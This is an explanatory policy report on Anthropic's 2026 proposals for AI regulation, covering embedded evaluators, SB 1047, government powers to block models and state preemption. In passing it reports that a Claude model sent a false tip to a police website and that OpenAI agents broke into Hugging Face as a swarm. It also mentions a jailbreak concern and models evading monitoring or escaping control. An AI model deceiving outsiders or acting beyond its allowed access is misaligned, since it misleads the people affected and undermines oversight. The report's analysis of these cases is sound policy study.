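In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outsiders much closer access. He had two new worries: AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted together as a swarm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, a team from an outside body with ongoing access much like an employee's. He gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an example of a suitable body, and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

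This would address a weakness in all published reports. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called this the essay's most important admission. An evaluator who reads only what the company has written can find errors in it, but someone who works inside the company is more likely to notice what it left out.

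On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined five principles for legislation. Three of them concern testing and reporting, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. They would have to disclose "serious incidents", and share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators".
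- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

The other two principles would limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

In the Lantern example, the first principle would require the company to assess the model before anyone used it internally, and someone outside the company would probably learn of the threefold result before release. Because the principle says "and/or", a law could satisfy it by requiring the company to send the result to evaluators but not to the government. The second principle is closer to Amodei's 2023 testimony than to the June framework, since outsiders would do the testing.

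Anthropic has also taken some voluntary steps to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei hopes competitors will copy such practices, but he does not think this is enough. He wrote that even if most companies behaved well, a single one that did not could endanger everybody.

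Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stronger safety measures, objects to the strategy of leading by example. He argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". His criticism gives reason to doubt that voluntary steps will suffice, a doubt Amodei shares, and makes a binding rule for every company more attractive.

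### Two cases from 2026

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. The private version, which METR later read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

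This would not have triggered an incident report under SB 53 or the framework, because nobody had stolen a model, lost control of one or come to harm. But the framework lists automated research among its four risks, so a risk report would have to cover it and give "a representative picture of what the developer knows". The August report arguably fell short, since it left out the company's doubt about whether it was above or below two. Still, a regulator would struggle to prove that the difference between 1.97 and 2 made a report materially misleading. The public learned of the gap because an outsider had read both versions, which is a good argument for requiring such access.

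METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Those terms were better than the ones for a smaller review in October, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The June framework would also forbid evaluators to reveal confidential information, so a law on Anthropic's terms could leave similar gaps. A duty to show the redacted evidence to a government agency would help, but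 the framework does not include one.

In the second case, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

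The false tip almost certainly did not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, and it would not count under Anthropic's framework either. Both cover a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In this case the model misled the police, and nobody was hurt. A law based on Amodei's November principles might cover the case, depending on how Congress defined a "serious incident".

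Even a wider definition would not have removed the whole delay. The 15 days start when the company discovers an incident, or facts that point to one, and part of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that part either. Embedded evaluators might have caught the incident sooner, but only if they were monitoring the model's internet activity more closely than Anthropic's staff were.

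## Who may stop a dangerous model, and whether states keep their own rules

An alarming test result can keep a model off the market only if someone has the power to act on it. In 2024, Anthropic argued against giving California broad powers of this kind, but in June 2026 it asked for the federal government to have the power to block models. Four months later, safety advocates attacked the company over a draft bill that would have made such a power hard to use.

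### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt.

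Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and wanted to replace most of it with deterrence. Under pre-harm enforcement, California could sue the developer of Lantern, the hypothetical model that tripled novices' scores on a weapons-planning task, as soon as it judged the safeguards too weak. Under deterrence, the company would choose its own safeguards, and the state would mostly check that it published them and described them truthfully. If a terrorist then used Lantern to kill people, and a court found that the company's protocol had fallen short of best practice and contributed to the disaster, the company would share the liability.

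In a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safeguards. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying the policy to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things.

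In the letter, Anthropic also explained why developers should be liable for what other people do with their models. Courts rightly don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

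Anthropic promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it listed. The main ones were to:

- limit pre-harm enforcement to failures to write, publish or follow a protocol, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risks to public safety;
- make the quality of the protocol a factor in deciding liability after a catastrophe;
- abolish the Frontier Model Division;
- remove rules on cloud providers' customer checks and on uniform pricing;
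- narrow the protections for whistleblowers;
- lengthen the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

The threat of damages deters less well when the harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and no company could pay for a pandemic. The exception for imminent risks partly addresses this, and it shows that even in 2024 Anthropic accepted that a state should be able to act before a catastrophe.

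The committee adopted some of the amendments. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter of 21 August signed by Amodei, that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed. Legislators had dropped the Frontier Model Division, substantially narrowed pre-harm enforcement and tied liability to the quality of a company's protocol. But they had given some of the division's powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for compulsory private audits. The attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. The customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections also remained.

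Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this. He also suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Anthropic proposed its own mandatory testing regime 22 months later, which is consistent with that suggestion.

Newsom vetoed the bill. Amodei defended his strategy in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed in Chinese translation. He was fairly sure the original bill never had a chance, because every large AI company hated it and Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He noted that Anthropic was not yet a large company. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position. Anthropic also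 tried to soften the other companies' opposition, and he thinks it almost succeeded.

The veto is consistent with Amodei's view of the original bill, but his compromise failed too. He blames safety advocates for backing an overly strong bill and making it a partisan cause, which he thinks helped build the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026. It is hard to test that claim or to know whether a stronger endorsement would have persuaded Newsom, though "likely outweigh its costs" was weak support for a bill that most of the industry was lobbying against.

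### The blocking power in the June 2026 framework

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It was less sure how to do this than it was about testing and disclosure, and offered lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

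1. The developer had not completed and published its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

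The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

Most of these remedies would come after a release. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban applies to further models. If Lantern's developer published its documents on time, the agency might have no grounds to act until Lantern was public.

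Anthropic also listed safeguards against abuse of the power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue instead of imposing remedies itself. They could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, so an official could not act against Lantern if its developer and a competent evaluator both called it safe. They could also require equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, and give developers a fast appeal to the courts. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggested that a remedy could take effect provisionally and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

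### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

The government could already stop a model without any of these safeguards. On 12 June 2026, two days after releasing the framework, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. An export control directive had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models.

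The directive formally covered only foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it shut the models down worldwide, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning a limited way around its safeguards. The company replied that the capability at issue was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

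The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the few known facts showed no reasoned or transparent process, and argued that Congress should step in. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after it lost two products because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary. That experience may help explain why its next proposal protected developers more heavily, but it cannot explain the safeguards in the June framework, which Anthropic had published before the directive.

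### The October draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

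Suppose that Lantern's developer gets its threefold test result on 1 March and plans to release the model on 15 March. Under the draft, the government could have stopped the release in the following way:

1. **An evaluator sees the result.** The evaluator has certified its own fitness and registered with the Commerce Department. The developer may pay it, provided that the payment does not depend on its findings.
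2. **The evaluator decides whether the risk is imminent.** If it decides on 5 March that it is, it must tell Commerce by 8 March. If it decides that the risk is serious but not imminent, this duty does not apply.
3. **Commerce goes to a federal court.** It cannot simply rely on the evaluator's report and must make its own detailed case that Lantern meets the threshold.
4. **The judge decides.** The judge reviews every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.
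5. **If the judge refuses, the other routes are closed.** No other agency or official may suspend Lantern, and neither may a state legislature or state court on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Lantern could easily be released anyway. The test shows that novices write much better plans with its help, but not that anyone is about to carry one out, so a careful judge might well find that the risk is not imminent. Commerce would also have only a week between the evaluator's report and the release to build and win its case.

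The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds of harm and also requires an imminent risk. It differs mainly in who decides and who checks the evaluators.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses those that examine the largest developers | They certify themselves, and Commerce may not set standards for them |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
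| Threshold | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

### The critics

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the self-certified evaluators, predicting that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic had raised a similar concern in June, when it warned of "evaluator shopping". The draft omitted the licensing that the June framework had suggested, and barred Commerce from setting standards later.

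Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed the judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He also thought it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law, because it blocked states from acting. If he is right, the bill would have reduced the total power to stop dangerous models, although Anthropic presented it as a new power to do so.

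Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, agreed that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators and blocking. He thought it was better in some respects, citing its good provisions on companies' security and its coverage of containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. His broader complaint was that the draft was too rigid, because Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model and, with state laws displaced, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He found this indefensible for a company whose co-founder expects AI to be improving itself without human help as early as 2027.

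In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He takes the potential for abuse seriously, but points out that the Fable 5 episode shows the government can already take models down this way, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

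### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped for in law. He defended the use of courts to block a model, comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the language on preemption.

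Mowshowitz objected that "circulating a bill means circulating what you are asking for", so lawmakers would take the draft as a sign of what Anthropic could accept.

In his December post, Amodei went further than Cimino in admitting fault. He said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, that its preemption clause was too broad, and that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility. He also said he had not read the draft because it was a quick attempt to be helpful, not a serious push to pass a law. He said he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington for a serious push, as he had done with SB 1047.

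This makes it less likely that the draft was a considered change of policy. But the draft is hard to reconcile with another claim in the post, that Anthropic has always advocated exactly what it sets out in its frameworks and essays, because the June framework called for standards for evaluators and the October draft would have prevented Commerce from setting any. Congressional staff who received the draft had no way of knowing that Amodei hadn't read it.

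His best argument was that an agency that has to justify itself to a judge is often stricter in practice. An agency with unlimited power over releases, he wrote, never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving models too easily. He gave no examples, and the claim surely depends on the agency. Even if he is right, his argument does not require the judge to rule before the agency withdraws the model, because an agency that expects a court to review its order next week also has to prepare its reasons.

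In June, Anthropic suggested a provisional order that lapses unless a court upholds it. This would meet most of the concerns on both sides. Lantern would stay off the market while a judge considered the evidence, and an arbitrary order like the one against Fable 5 would not last long. Anthropic's proposal is also close to what Mowshowitz wants.

In the same post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support the five principles in his November essay, including a power to delay or block releases on safety grounds. He was unsure whether the company would draft legislation again, and thought it might be better to give lawmakers an informal framework to use in their own bills. Anthropic would then support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, depending on how well they matched its principles.

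### Preemption

Federal law can displace state law completely, or it can set a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a stolen model, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a minimum.

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic wrote that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time, so it was willing to see California go first. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. But according to Summify's *Don’t Freeze State AI Laws Without Federal Standards*, a summary of his remarks, he thought a well-designed federal standard that displaced state rules would work better than leaving regulation to the states.

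The June 2026 framework was more protective of the states. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the company's main condition, that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Even then, Anthropic wanted preemption to cover only the functions Congress had taken over, such as testing or the licensing of evaluators. Courts would resolve ambiguities in favor of the states, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still face claims under state law.

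The October draft did not meet that condition. It would have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while preserving those on child safety and civil rights. In exchange, it offered federal rules that critics considered weaker than a bill already before Congress. Cimino said afterwards that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. In December, Amodei said federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, not a maximum.

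A floor may be difficult to get through Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Industry groups want preemption too. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade association CCIA was still arguing for a single national rulebook in late November, after technology companies had lost that fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. Cimino acknowledged that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also limit regulation. Amodei has not said whether Anthropic would still accept a ceiling in exchange for strong federal rules.
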